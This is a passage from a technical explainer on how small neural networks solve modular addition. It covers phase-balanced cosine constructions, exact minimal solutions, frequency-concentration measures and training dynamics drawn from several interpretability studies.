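Two proofs for ReLU followed in 2026. Swaroop's applies to any modulus, with the frequencies assigned in sequence. The neurons' contributions are independent and bounded, so by the law of large numbers their average approaches its expected value as N grows. The correct score then grows like 0.135 · N. For a wrong answer, the expected contributions at different frequencies cancel over every full cycle of p neurons, and the remainder never exceeds 0.135 · (p − 1). With probability 1, the correct score is therefore the highest once N is large enough.

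The proof for odd primes in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* allows any non-zero frequencies, even the same one in every neuron. It also puts a number on the risk. For one pair (a, b), the chance of a wrong answer is at most

2p · exp(−NΔ²/72), with Δ = (4/(3π²)) · (1 − cos(2π/p)).

Here Δ is the smallest average lead per neuron that the correct answer can have over a wrong one. At p = 97 it is about 0.0003, and the bound stays above 1, so it guarantees nothing, until the network has about 4.7 billion neurons. This number is so large almost entirely because the bound allows for the worst choice of frequencies. If the frequencies are evenly spread, the average lead per neuron is 0.135, and the same argument gives a guarantee from about 21,000 neurons. That is still far more than the 384 neurons with which Swaroop's constructed ReLU networks got 99.87% of sums right.

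Neither proof gives a usable formula for a ReLU network's scores at a finite width. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* notes that nobody has an explicit solution for the weights of trained ReLU networks either, although they develop the same periodic pattern.

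## Can the phases be chosen so that the errors cancel exactly?

With the right phases, six neurons at one frequency can cancel all eight noise waves exactly, and no smaller group can. At p = 97, six neurons at each of the 48 non-zero frequencies give a network of 288 neurons that gets every sum right by the same gap. With random phases, fewer than 288 neurons can reach near-perfect accuracy, but the scores are never exact.

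### Seven conditions for one frequency

Within a frequency group, a given noise wave differs from neuron to neuron only in its leftover phase. For the wave cos C, the group's total is

Σ cos(2πkc/p + x),

where the sum runs over the neurons in the group and x is each neuron's φ_a + φ_b. Draw an arrow of length 1 at the angle x for every neuron and lay the arrows end to end. If they lead back to the starting point, the total is zero for every c. If they don't, a wave remains, and its amplitude grows with the distance between start and finish. In symbols, the condition for cancellation is

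Σ exp(i·x) = 0.

The same condition applies to the other noise waves, each with its own x:

| Noise wave | Angle x whose arrows must cancel |
|---|---|
| cos C | φ_a + φ_b |
| cos(A + B + C) | 2(φ_a + φ_b) |
| cos(2A − C) and cos(2B − C) | φ_a − φ_b |
| cos(2A + C) | 3φ_a + φ_b |
| cos(2B + C) | φ_a + 3φ_b |
| cos(A − B + C) | 2φ_a |
| cos(A − B − C) | 2φ_b |

Eight waves give seven conditions because cos(2A − C) and cos(2B − C) have opposite leftover phases. Their sets of arrows are mirror images, so if one set cancels, the other does too. The conditions assume that all the neurons satisfy the phase-sum rule and have the same amplitude.

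When p is odd, all seven conditions are necessary for the errors to cancel exactly. Each noise wave varies differently with a, b and c, so one can't cancel another. Neurons at a different frequency can't cancel them either, because their output weights vary with c at that other frequency.

### A group of six

If the angle x grows by a fixed step from each neuron to the next, and n steps make a whole number of turns, then the n arrows sum to zero. The exception is when a single step is itself a whole number of turns, because then all the arrows point the same way.

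This makes it easy to find a solution. Number six neurons from j = 0 to j = 5 and set

φ_a = 60°·j, φ_b = 240°·j, φ_c = 300°·j.

The phase-sum rule holds, since 60° + 240° = 300°. In the order of the table above, the seven angles grow by 300°, 240°, 180°, 60°, 60°, 120° and 120° per neuron. For instance, φ_a + 3φ_b grows by 60° + 720°, which is equivalent to 60° because 720° is two whole turns. Six steps of any of these sizes make a whole number of turns and one step doesn't, so all seven conditions hold.

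In the earlier example with p = 7, k = 2, a = 3 and b = 5, the six balanced neurons contribute the following to the score of the correct answer, 1:

| j | φ_a | φ_b | φ_c | Squared sum | Output weight at c = 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0.077 | −0.223 | −0.017 |
| 1 | 60° | 240° | 300° | 3.294 | 0.733 | 2.415 |
| 2 | 120° | 120° | 240° | 0.194 | 0.956 | 0.185 |
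| 3 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 2.324 | 0.223 | 0.517 |
| 4 | 240° | 240° | 120° | 0.026 | −0.733 | −0.019 |
| 5 | 300° | 120° | 60° | 0.084 | −0.956 | −0.081 |

The total is 3, which is exactly the sum of six signal waves of height ½, so the errors cancel. Candidates 4 and 5 score 1.87, candidates 0 and 2 score −0.67, and candidates 3 and 6 score −2.70, all of which match 3 · cos(2π·2(a + b − c)/7). Most of the score for this pair comes from neurons 1 and 3, while other neurons contribute most for other pairs.

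Adding the same six phase settings at k = 1 and k = 3 gives a network of 18 neurons. Its score is 9 at the correct answer and −1.5 at each of the six wrong ones, for all 49 pairs.

Other angles work too. Adding one constant to every φ_a in the group and another to every φ_b, with φ_c still following the rule, rotates each set of arrows as a whole and leaves its sum at zero. Each frequency group can have its own two constants. Combining two balanced groups at the same frequency gives another balanced group, so there are balanced groups of 12, 18 and so on. Someone looking at the weights could easily mistake the phases for random ones.

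Balanced phases also remove the squared error that random phases leave. At p = 97, if the amplitude makes the spike 1 unit high, the balanced network needs 288 neurons to bring the error down to 0.01, compared with nearly 39,000 for random phases. The remaining error comes from the constant offset, which makes every score 1/97 too low. One more neuron with constant lists (k = 0) can raise every score by 1/97, so 289 neurons bring the error to exactly zero.

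### Why five neurons are too few

No evenly stepped group of five or fewer neurons cancels the errors exactly, as checking each size shows. A single neuron has no other neuron to cancel its errors. With two, each phase can only step by 0° or 180°, and doubling either gives a whole number of turns, so the 2φ_a condition fails.

With three neurons, each phase must increase by 120° or 240° from one neuron to the next. If φ_a and φ_b increase by the same amount, φ_a − φ_b stays constant. If they increase by different amounts, φ_a + φ_b grows by 360° at each step. With four neurons, the conditions on 2φ_a and 2φ_b allow only steps of 90° and 270°. The steps in φ_a and φ_b then always add up to a multiple of 180°, so 2(φ_a + φ_b) changes by a multiple of 360°.

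With five, let t be the step of φ_a. The step of φ_b can then only be t, 2t, 3t or 4t, up to whole turns. A step of t breaks the condition on φ_a − φ_b, 2t breaks the one on 3φ_a + φ_b, 3t breaks the one on φ_a + 3φ_b, and 4t breaks the one on φ_a + φ_b.

Uneven steps don't help, though showing this takes a little more algebra. Write s for φ_a + φ_b and d for φ_a − φ_b. Two of the seven conditions concern only s and 2s. The other five, after some mirroring, require the arrows at d − 2s, d − s, d, d + s and d + 2s to cancel. For five or fewer neurons, these five equations have only one kind of solution: the neurons fall into sets that share a value of s, and within each set the arrows at angle d cancel among themselves. (The equations form what algebra textbooks call a Vandermonde system, which rules out anything else.)

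A set needs at least two neurons to cancel, so five neurons can form at most two sets. Two sets cannot satisfy the conditions on s and 2s at the same time. For the arrows at s to cancel, the sets must be equally large and point in opposite directions, but doubling the angles then makes all the arrows point the same way. The minimum is therefore six neurons, if they have equal amplitudes and obey the phase-sum rule.

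### The eight-neuron solution

The most common exact solution in the literature uses eight neurons per frequency. Morwani and colleagues published it in 2023 in the proof of their margin theorem. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) give a similar one in *Why Do You Grok?*, and Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) prove in *Symmetry without a manifold* that it works for any set of frequencies. All three papers write it with sines and cosines, which makes its connection to Gromov's formula hard to see.

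Write α, β and γ for 2πka/p, 2πkb/p and 2πkc/p. The target is the signal wave, which expands to

cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β)·cos γ + sin(α + β)·sin γ.

(Mohamadi and colleagues print this identity with a minus sign, which would move the peak to c = −(a + b).) A squaring neuron can't multiply two inputs directly, but the difference of two squares can:

(cos α + cos β)² − (cos α − cos β)² = 4·cos α·cos β.

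The squares of the single terms cancel. Another pair of neurons gives 4·sin α·sin β in the same way, and subtracting this from the first pair's result gives 4·cos(α + β). Four more neurons, each combining a sine with a cosine, give 4·sin(α + β). The output weights multiply the first group by cos γ and the second by sin γ, with the appropriate signs, and the total is 4·cos(α + β − γ).

A sine is a cosine with a phase of 270°, and a minus sign adds 180°. The eight neurons can therefore be written with phases:

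| u(a) | v(b) | w(c) | φ_a | φ_b | φ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos α | cos β | cos γ | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| cos α | −cos β | −cos γ | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| sin α | sin β | −cos γ | 270° | 270° | 180° |
| sin α | −sin β | cos γ | 270° | 90° | 0° |
| sin α | cos β | sin γ | 270° | 0° | 270° |
| sin α | −cos β | −sin γ | 270° | 180° | 90° |
| cos α | sin β | sin γ | 0° | 270° | 270° |
| cos α | −sin β | −sin γ | 0° | 90° | 90° |

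In every row, φ_c equals φ_a + φ_b up to a multiple of 360°, so the eight-neuron solution is the cosine construction with all phases at multiples of 90°. It contains every such neuron. There are 16 ways to choose φ_a and φ_b from the four multiples, but adding 180° to both only flips the sign of the sum, which squaring removes, so the 16 choices give eight different neurons.

Kam and colleagues checked the formula numerically at p = 47 with 1, 4 and all 23 frequencies, and found agreement to about 14 decimal places. (The appendix by Morwani and colleagues leaves out the offset of −½ at the wrong answers, a slip that doesn't affect their proof.)

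### How many neurons an exact solution takes

Eight neurons at each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies give a total width of 4(p − 1), the width the margin theorem requires. The theorem's proof needs a network that gives all wrong answers the same score for every input pair. Using six neurons per frequency also produces such a network, so the same proof works for widths of 3(p − 1) or more.

Mohamadi and colleagues start with 8p neurons because they include every k from 0 to p − 1. They note that 4p are enough when p is odd, since k and p − k give the same wave. They needed an exact network with small weights for a theorem about grokking. Under this theorem, a network does well on unseen examples if it fits enough training examples perfectly and its largest weight is about as small as possible.

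One of Tian's solutions in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* also uses six neurons per frequency. Another uses six at one frequency and only four at each of the others. Four neurons can cancel every noise wave except cos C, which depends only on c and so favours the same candidates whatever the inputs are. Tian cancels this bias by adding further waves to the output weights of the group of six. This works because the squared sums of a balanced group of six add up to 6 for every input pair (as in the example above), so adding the same wave to all six output lists changes each candidate's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the inputs. The output lists of those six neurons are then no longer single cosines, so the network is slightly outside the cosine construction.

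Morwani and colleagues describe an exact solution that uses no waves. It stores the table entry by entry, with two neurons for each pair of inputs. One neuron responds to the sum of two one-hot lists and the other to their difference, and the difference between the two squares is non-zero only for the stored pair. The method would work equally well for a table filled in at random.

| Exact solution | Neurons | At p = 97 |
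|---|---|---|
| Four per frequency, with one group of six | 2p | 194 |
| Six per frequency | 3(p − 1) | 288 |
| Eight per frequency | 4(p − 1) | 384 |
| Two per table entry | 2p² | 18,818 |

Trained networks need far fewer neurons than the eight-neuron solution to get most sums right. Kam and colleagues trained networks with the quadratic activation on half of the table and recorded the width at which accuracy on the other half passed 90%. At p = 47 it was about 31 neurons, whereas the eight-neuron solution uses 4(p − 1) = 184. The required width fell from 34 at p = 23 to 27 at p = 113, while 4(p − 1) rises from 88 to 448. Kam and colleagues attribute the fall to the larger number of training pairs per frequency.

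A network of 27 neurons can fit at most four balanced groups, but there are 56 frequencies at p = 113, so the network must leave out most frequencies, work despite some noise, or both. The section on trained phases discusses whether wider trained networks have balanced phases.

### What more frequencies add

If p is prime, a single balanced group already gives the correct answer the highest score for every pair. With six neurons, the score of candidate c is 3·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), and its gap over the best wrong answer is

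3·(1 − cos(2π/p)).

At p = 97, the gap is 0.006 with one frequency and 145.5 with all 48. The larger network has 48 times as many neurons, which explains only a small part of the difference, because the gap would be 0.30 if all 288 neurons shared one frequency.

The gap depends on which frequencies are present as well as on how many. For the lowest K frequencies, Kam and colleagues give a closed formula for the sum of the cosines, from which the gap at six neurons per frequency is

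3·(K + ½ − sin((2K + 1)π/p) / (2·sin(π/p))), for K below (p − 1)/2.

With all frequencies the sine in the numerator is zero, and the expression also gives the right value. At p = 97 the results are:

| Frequencies | Neurons | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 0.031 |
| 1 to 4 | 24 | 0.19 |
| 1 to 8 | 48 | 1.26 |
| 1 to 24 | 144 | 27.2 |
| 1 to 48 | 288 | 145.5 |

For small K the gap grows roughly as K³. But low frequencies are a poor choice, because a + b + 1 scores almost as well as a + b on each. With the same 12 neurons, frequencies 1 and 22 give a gap of 0.60, which is 19 times the gap for frequencies 1 and 2. At a wrong answer where one of these waves is close to its peak, the other is further from its peak. McCracken and colleagues describe the general pattern, which is that a wrong answer at distance d from the right one scores nearly as high only if kd/p is close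 to a whole number for every frequency k in the network.

He et al. measured how the cross-entropy loss depends on the number of frequencies, using 128 neurons, p = 23 and equal amplitudes. This loss is near zero when the correct answer leads by a wide gap. Averaged over all choices of frequencies, it was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11.

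Larger weights can make up for missing frequencies, because every score is proportional to the cube of the amplitude. Six neurons at one frequency would match the gap of 145.5 if all their weights were about 28 times as large. Kam and colleagues point out that, with no limit on the weights, any non-empty set of frequencies can bring the cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero when p is prime.

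When a network's total strength is limited, the gap depends on how the network divides that strength between frequencies. Kam and colleagues prove that, if the squares of the frequencies' coefficients in the score have a fixed total, equal coefficients give the largest gap when all frequencies are present. Equal coefficients do not give the largest gap when only a subset is present. At p = 47, unequal coefficients raised the gap by 25% for the lowest 4 frequencies and by 28% for the lowest 10.

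A network must use every non-zero frequency to have the largest possible margin for its weight size. Morwani and colleagues prove this by taking the Fourier transform of the ideal scores, in which every wrong answer scores the same amount below the correct one. That transform contains the signal wave at every non-zero frequency, and a neuron with cosine weights can supply that wave only at the neuron's own frequency.

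### When both inputs share one list

When a and b share one input list, as in the networks of He and colleagues, φ_a − φ_b is zero for every neuron. The condition for cancellation then fails no matter how many neurons the group has, so the false peaks at 2a and 2b remain.

The other six conditions become simpler. With φ for the shared input phase, all their angles are equal to 2φ or 4φ, so two conditions remain:

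Σ exp(2iφ) = 0 and Σ exp(4iφ) = 0.

He et al. print the sum inside the exponential, where the result could never be zero, but their proof uses the conditions as given here. Three neurons with φ = 0°, 60° and 120° satisfy both conditions, but two neurons can't. Tian also arrived at three neurons per frequency, after removing the loss term that penalises the waves cos(2A ± C) and cos(2B ± C).

With n neurons at every non-zero frequency, He and colleagues show that the score of candidate c is

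(n/2) · (−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b]),

for amplitude 1 and odd p, where each square bracket is 1 if the equation in it holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, nine neurons give 3.75 to the correct answer 1, 1.125 to candidates 6 and 3, and −1.5 to the other four.

The false peaks come from a factor that no choice of phases can change. With a shared list, the squared sum of a neuron is

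4·cos²(πk(a − b)/p) · cos²(πk(a + b)/p + φ).

The first part is the same for every neuron in the frequency group. For some pairs it is close to zero, so that frequency contributes almost nothing. The frequencies affected differ from pair to pair, so the waves no longer add up to a clean spike. Separate lists avoid this because the neurons in a group can have different values of φ_a − φ_b, so some respond strongly when others don't.

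For odd p, the gap is np/8 when a and b differ, which is half the gap that separate lists would give with the same number of neurons. When a = b, the false peaks coincide with the true one and the gap is np/2. With three neurons per frequency and p = 97, the gap is at least 36, which is large enough to make the cross-entropy loss negligible.

The false peaks matter more under squared error. If the true peak has height 1, the two false peaks each have height ½ and together add 0.5 to the error. Scaling the output down reduces the total error to about a third at best, and adding neurons doesn't reduce it further.

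An even modulus p causes a worse problem. If b = a + p/2, then 2a and 2b are the same candidate modulo p. The two false peaks therefore add up to the height of the true one, and the network scores both answers equally.

The two conditions on φ also account for an odd result in the experiments of He and colleagues. They kept all the frequencies at p = 23 but spread the phases evenly over only part of the circle. The loss did not fall steadily as the range widened:

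| Range of φ | Average arrow at 2φ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 72° | 0.76 | 4.82 |
| 0° to 144° | 0.23 | 0.0020 |
| 0° to 216° | 0.16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0° to 288° | 0.19 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0° to 360° | 0 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The middle column, calculated here for a continuous spread of phases, is the length of the average arrow at angle 2φ. It measures how much of the largest noise wave, cos C, remains. The loss rises and falls with it, including the increase at 288°. A spread of half a circle would satisfy both conditions, because 2φ then makes a full turn. 216° is closer to half a circle than 288° is to either a half or a full circle.

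## Do trained neurons hold a single cosine wave, and at which frequencies?

In networks that have learned the task, most active neurons have the same dominant frequency in all their weight lists, and wide networks cover nearly the whole range of frequencies. ReLU networks can learn a wave that is closer to a square wave than a cosine. Training with the quadratic activation can leave almost half of the neurons empty.

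### Two ways to score a spectrum

A network with 256 neurons has 768 weight lists, so researchers reduce each list's spectrum to a single number. Gromov took one such number, the inverse participation ratio (IPR), from the physics of localised waves. It uses the complex form of the DFT, which has p components and splits a wave at frequency k equally between components k and p − k. A component's power is the square of its size, and s is its share of the total power. Then

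IPR = Σ s²,

where the sum runs over all p components.

For p = 7, a cosine with k = 2 has half its power on component 2 and half on component 5, so its IPR is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A list with a single 1 and six 0s has a seventh of its power on each component, so its IPR is 7 · (1/7)² = 1/7. Doshi and colleagues give the IPR's range as 1/p to 1, but for odd p only a constant list reaches 1. Counting k and p − k as one component raises a cosine's IPR from 0.5 to 1.

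Swaroop's periodicity score is the size of the largest component divided by the average size of all components except the constant one. For the cosine at p = 7, two of the six components are equal in size and the other four are zero, so the average is a third of the largest and the score is 3. The list with a single 1 scores 1.

At p = 97, the two measures give these values:

| List of 97 weights | IPR | Periodicity score |
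|---|---|---|
| One cosine | 0.50 | 48 |
| Two cosines of equal amplitude | 0.25 | 24 |
| Square wave | 0.33 | 16 |
| Random numbers | 0.02 | 2 to 3 |
| A single 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

The IPR and the periodicity score rank the square wave and the pair of cosines in opposite orders. A square wave has 81% of its power at one frequency and the rest in many small components. These components barely affect the IPR, which squares each share of the power, but they lower the periodicity score by raising the average size it divides by. A neuron can therefore have a low periodicity score without mixing several strong frequencies.

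### How the spectrum sharpens in training

Gromov averaged the IPR over all neurons and plotted it during training with AdamW. It rose slowly at first, then faster as the network began to grok. It rose fastest after test accuracy had reached 100%, then levelled off below the value for the hand-written weights. The network therefore got every sum right while its weights were still far from clean waves. This fits the earlier finding that the highest score is usually correct long before the noise is small.

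Gromov attributes the final gap to noise left in the weights and found that more training and more data narrow it. The average alone can't show how that noise is spread across the neurons. If the ideal value is 0.5, an average of 0.4 could mean that every neuron has about 89% of its power at one frequency, or that four fifths of the neurons are perfect and the rest are random.

Histograms of IPR across individual neurons separate these cases. Doshi and colleagues averaged the IPR over each neuron's three lists and found that the whole distribution moves to higher values after grokking. When they replaced 35% of the training labels with random ones and trained without weight decay or other regularisation, the histogram had two peaks. The network memorised the false labels and still did almost perfectly on unseen sums. Their pruning experiments linked the low-IPR neurons to memorising the false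 labels and the high-IPR neurons to solving the unseen sums.

Swaroop's measurements show that the three lists in some neurons share a frequency even before their spectra develop clear peaks. When three ReLU networks first reached 99% training accuracy, they got almost none of the unseen sums right, and their average periodicity score was 2.57, no higher than for random weights. Yet in 16% of the neurons, all three lists had their largest component at the same frequency. With 48 possible frequencies, about 0.04% would match by chance. By the end of training, the share was 95%.

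### Two trained ReLU networks

The most detailed measurements come from two 2026 studies with quite different set-ups:

| | He and colleagues | Swaroop |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus p | 23 | 97 |
| Hidden neurons | 512 | 256 |
| Input lists per neuron | 1, shared by a and b | 2 |
| Training pairs | all 529 | 30% of 9,409 |
| Optimiser | AdamW, step size 0.0001 | AdamW, step size 0.001 |
| Non-zero frequencies available | 11 | 48 |
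| Neurons per available frequency | 47 | 5 |

Both networks use ReLU and the cross-entropy loss. He and colleagues trained on the whole table because this made training more stable and the weights easier to interpret. Their main experiment therefore does not measure performance on unseen sums, but they also ran a version with a quarter of the table withheld.

After training, every neuron in the network of He and colleagues had one dominant frequency, the same in its input and output weights. In the three neurons they plotted, cosines with the frequency, amplitude and phase from the DFT matched the weights almost exactly. All 11 frequencies were present in the network. The amplitudes were nearly equal across neurons, as the construction requires, so no neuron dominated the total. They report the same pattern for other moduli if the network is wide enough and well trained.

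Swaroop repeated the training with 15 random seeds, which set the initial weights. A neuron's three lists had the same dominant frequency in 95.94% of neurons, with a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points between seeds. They did so in every neuron with a periodicity score above 7.5, Swaroop's threshold for calling a neuron structured. A list with 62% of its power at one frequency and the rest spread evenly would just reach this score.

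Most neurons score above 7.5 and the rest below 5, so any threshold between 6 and 9 gives almost the same two groups. In the three networks for which Swaroop gives a count, about 233 of the 256 neurons were structured. The other 23 or so had smaller output weights and hardly affected the answers. About half of these 23 still had the same dominant frequency in all three lists, far more than chance would produce.

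The dominant frequencies were spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48. If each of 256 neurons were randomly assigned one of 48 frequencies, fewer than one frequency per network would be missing on average. Gromov's construction assigns frequencies so that the coverage is even, but at this width random assignment does nearly as well.

### Square waves instead of cosines

The input lists in Swaroop's ReLU networks have the frequencies of the construction but a different shape, which Swaroop calls a near-binary square wave. Most weights are close to either one high value or one low value, and intermediate weights appear only where the wave changes sign.

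Swaroop measures how square a wave is by the share of weights within 10% of its high or low level. The share is 1 for a perfect square wave and about 0.30 for a cosine. The ReLU networks averaged 0.68, so about a third of their weights lie between the levels.

The spectrum also suggests a square wave with rounded edges. A perfect square wave at frequency k contains weaker waves at 3k and 5k, with a third and a fifth of the main wave's amplitude. In the widest ReLU networks, the measured ratios were 0.22 and 0.07, while those for other multiples of k were between 0.04 and 0.06. The wave at 3k is clearly present, but the one at 5k is barely stronger than those at the other multiples.

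Swaroop also compared how well square waves and cosines fit the weights, and found a highly significant difference in all 15 seeds. But the test is whether structured neurons favour the square wave more than unstructured ones do, which is weaker than showing that a square wave fits structured neurons better than a cosine does. The extra wave at 3k is more direct evidence for a square wave.

The activation appears to matter for the shape. Swaroop trained three networks with each of five activations, including two smooth relatives of ReLU (GELU and SiLU) and the S-shaped function tanh:

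| Activation | Structured neurons | Neurons whose frequencies agree | Weights near the two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 233 of 256 | 95% | 0.68 |
| GELU | 228 of 256 | 92% | 0.38 |
| SiLU | 242 of 256 | 96% | 0.40 |
| Tanh | 251 of 256 | 99% | 0.43 |
| Square | 81 of about 136 in use | 70% | 0.27 |

Only ReLU gives a value far above 0.30, the value for a cosine. The square activation, for which Gromov derived cosine weights, gives a value close to 0.30.

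Swaroop suggests that training favours whichever shape gives the more accurate network. In hand-built networks with 64 neurons and random phases, square input waves raise accuracy from 0.365 to 0.445 with ReLU but lower it from 0.956 to 0.80 with the quadratic activation. This can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues also trained ReLU networks and found weights that match cosines almost exactly. The two experiments differ in modulus, width, training data, step size and the number of input lists, any of which might affect the shape.

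The difference in shape has a limited effect on the construction, because a square wave's strongest component is a cosine at frequency k, so the signal wave is still present. The weaker components at 3k and 5k add input waves that the nine-wave expansion does not include. Swaroop did not analyse the shape of the output lists, so it is unclear how close they are to pure cosines.

### Empty neurons

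Gromov derived the construction for the quadratic activation, but in Swaroop's experiments individual neurons match it least well in networks with this activation. In these networks, 47% of the neurons have input weights that are all within 0.0001 of zero. Swaroop calls these neurons dead and found none with the other four activations.

The dead neurons also inflate the count of structured neurons. The periodicity score does not depend on the size of the weights, so a tiny wave can score as high as a large one. About 151 neurons pass the threshold when dead neurons are included, compared with 81 when they are excluded. Among the neurons still in use, only 60% are structured, and the three lists have the same frequency in 70%. The networks still got almost all the withheld sums right.

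A neuron with the quadratic activation can die because its weights grow slowly when they are small. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives equations for this early stage, when all the weights are small and the network trains on the full table for a prime p. Each frequency in each neuron then evolves separately. The component in one list grows in proportion to the product of the matching components in the other two, while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to its own size. If all three amplitudes equal A and their phases are aligned, the equations reduce to

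dA/dt = C·A² − λ·A,

where C is a positive constant and λ is the strength of weight decay.

The amplitude grows if A is above λ/C and shrinks towards zero if it is below. A neuron dies if all its frequencies start below the threshold. The derivation requires an activation that is smooth near zero and has a squared term there, so it does not cover ReLU.

Experiments with GELU in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* show the same kind of selection. The networks trained on 80% of the table, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. With weight decay, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had most of their power at one frequency. Without weight decay, the network memorised every training label, including the random ones, and got none of the unseen sums right.

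### Why one frequency wins

The same equation explains why a growing neuron usually ends up with one frequency. Without weight decay, its solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − C·A₀·t),

where A₀ is the starting amplitude. This grows without limit as t approaches 1/(C·A₀), so a small early lead becomes a very large one. Suppose one frequency starts 10% higher than another. By the time the leader's amplitude becomes infinite in the formula, the other has grown only elevenfold. In a real network the equation stops applying before then, because it assumes small weights, but by that point the leader is far ahead.

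He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. In each neuron, a frequency's ticket is its starting amplitude and how well its starting phases are aligned, and the frequency with the best combination comes to dominate. Because the starting weights are random, different frequencies dominate different neurons, which explains why a wide network covers the whole range of frequencies.

When He and colleagues withheld a quarter of the table's pairs from training, all the frequencies in a neuron kept growing at different rates while the network memorised its training examples. Weight decay removed the weaker frequencies only later, as the test loss fell sharply. A neuron can therefore contain a mixture of frequencies during memorisation, even if one is already the strongest.

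Kam and colleagues measured this mixture in networks with the quadratic activation. They varied the modulus from 23 to 113, the width from 8 to 128 neurons and the weight decay from 0 to 4. They measured the effective number of frequencies per neuron with the participation ratio, which is 1 divided by the IPR, with k and p − k counted as one component. Neurons with larger weights count more in the average across neurons, so dead neurons hardly affect it.

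In the 251 configurations with more than 99% test accuracy, the average participation ratio ranged from 1.04 to 1.76, with a median of 1.139. A ratio of 1.139 means that about 94% of a neuron's power is at one frequency, if the rest is thinly spread. Across all configurations, the average ratio reached 6.61. It was above 3 in 130 of them, all with weight decay of 0.25 or less and accuracy of 90.3% or less.

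Kam and colleagues conclude that the single-frequency pattern comes from weight decay, not the architecture. In their results, neurons strongly mixed frequencies only when weight decay was low and the network had failed to solve the task. This doesn't show that weight decay is always necessary, and Gromov found periodic weights after plain gradient descent without it, though training took longer. Weight decay may mainly speed up the removal of weaker frequencies.

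Networks can also form single-frequency neurons without solving the task. Swaroop trained ReLU networks with 30% of the training labels wrong, and these networks got only 0.4% of the unseen sums right. They had fewer structured neurons than networks trained on correct labels, but the dominant frequencies of those neurons' three lists still agreed in every case.

### A neuron that never settles

Memana proved in August 2026 that a single neuron trained by gradient descent need not end up with one frequency. The proof covers a ReLU neuron trained on the whole table with cross-entropy loss, no weight decay and a prime p of at least 5. In its simplest version, the weights follow the gradient continuously instead of moving in steps.

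The starting weights make the summed input positive for only one pair, a = 0 and b = 0. The output weight for the correct answer, 0, starts below the others, so the neuron makes the network's answer for this pair worse. Gradient descent reduces the error in two ways at once. It raises the output weight at 0, and it lowers the neuron's summed input. Let ε be the starting sum and −A the starting output weight at 0, with the other output weights at zero. If

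A² > p·ε² / (2(p − 1)),

the summed input reaches zero before the output weight can recover. For p = 97, this means that A must be more than about 0.71ε. The neuron then outputs 0 for every pair, receives no further gradient and stops changing.

Each of its three lists is now a constant plus a single spike at position 0. A spike has equal power at every frequency, so once the constant is removed, each frequency holds 2/(p − 1) of the total. At p = 97 this is about 2%, whereas a single wave would have all its power at one frequency. For p = 3 there is only one non-zero frequency, so any list is a constant plus a single wave.

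Starting weights close enough to these fail in a similar way, so randomly drawn weights have a positive probability of failing. That probability may be extremely small at p = 97, because the proof applies only when 9,408 of the 9,409 sums start negative. In an appendix developed with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, Memana gives another example in which the neuron stays active but memorises one table entry, again with a flat spectrum. The appendix also covers ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size, but not AdamW or activations that are positive everywhere.

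These results do not conflict with the measurements in wide networks. They rule out a general theorem that every active neuron must end up with a single wave, but they do not show how often neurons fail to do so in networks that can solve the task.

### How many frequencies a network uses

Under the margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues, a network must use every non-zero frequency to reach the largest possible margin. The theorem assumes a quadratic activation, a minimum width and an unusual measure of overall weight size. This measure is the sum of the cubes of the neurons' sizes, where a neuron's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Ordinary weight decay penalises the squares of these sizes instead, so the theorem does not directly describe networks trained with it.

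Neither of the two ReLU studies meets the theorem's conditions, because the theorem requires a different activation. Swaroop's networks are also too narrow. Even so, the neurons in both studies cover the whole range of frequencies, which suggests that the pattern also holds outside those conditions.

The other answer comes from McCracken and colleagues, whose logarithmic bound applies to randomly drawn frequencies without noise waves. With m such frequencies of equal amplitude, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δ·m with probability at least ρ if

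m > (2·ln p − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The number of frequencies needed also depends on the size of the lead. At p = 97 and ρ = 0.9, a lead of a tenth of the correct score requires six frequencies, and a lead of half requires 15. Using all 48 gives a lead slightly larger than the correct score, because the wrong answers score below zero. The two theorems are therefore compatible, since a few frequencies can give a workable margin but the largest margin requires all of them.

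Which of these a trained network resembles depends on its architecture. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in networks trained on moduli from 59 to 66. Networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer used nearly all the available frequencies. Adding another hidden layer, or a table that converts each input number into 128 trainable numbers before the hidden layer, sharply reduced the count. In these networks and in transformers, the count grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which had such a table and used only five of 56 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why these changes in architecture have this effect.

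In narrow networks, width limits the number of frequencies. Kam and colleagues compared the effective number of frequencies in a whole network with what they would expect if each neuron picked one at random. With K available frequencies and N neurons of equal strength, the expected number is approximately

N·K / (N + K − 1).

Their measurements at weight decay 1 follow this formula fairly closely:

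| Width N | p = 23 (K = 11): measured / predicted | p = 47 (K = 23): measured / predicted | p = 113 (K = 56): measured / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 6.3 / 6.1 | 7.7 / 7.1 |
| 32 | 9.7 / 8.4 | 16.0 / 13.6 | 23.5 / 20.6 |
| 128 | 11.0 / 10.2 | 22.4 / 19.6 | 41.8 / 39.2 |

The effective number is lower than a plain count of the frequencies present because it gives less weight to frequencies with less power. Across all moduli and widths, the formula explains about 91% of the variation without any fitted constants. The measured values are on average 13% higher than it predicts, so the trained networks spread their power slightly more evenly than random choice would.

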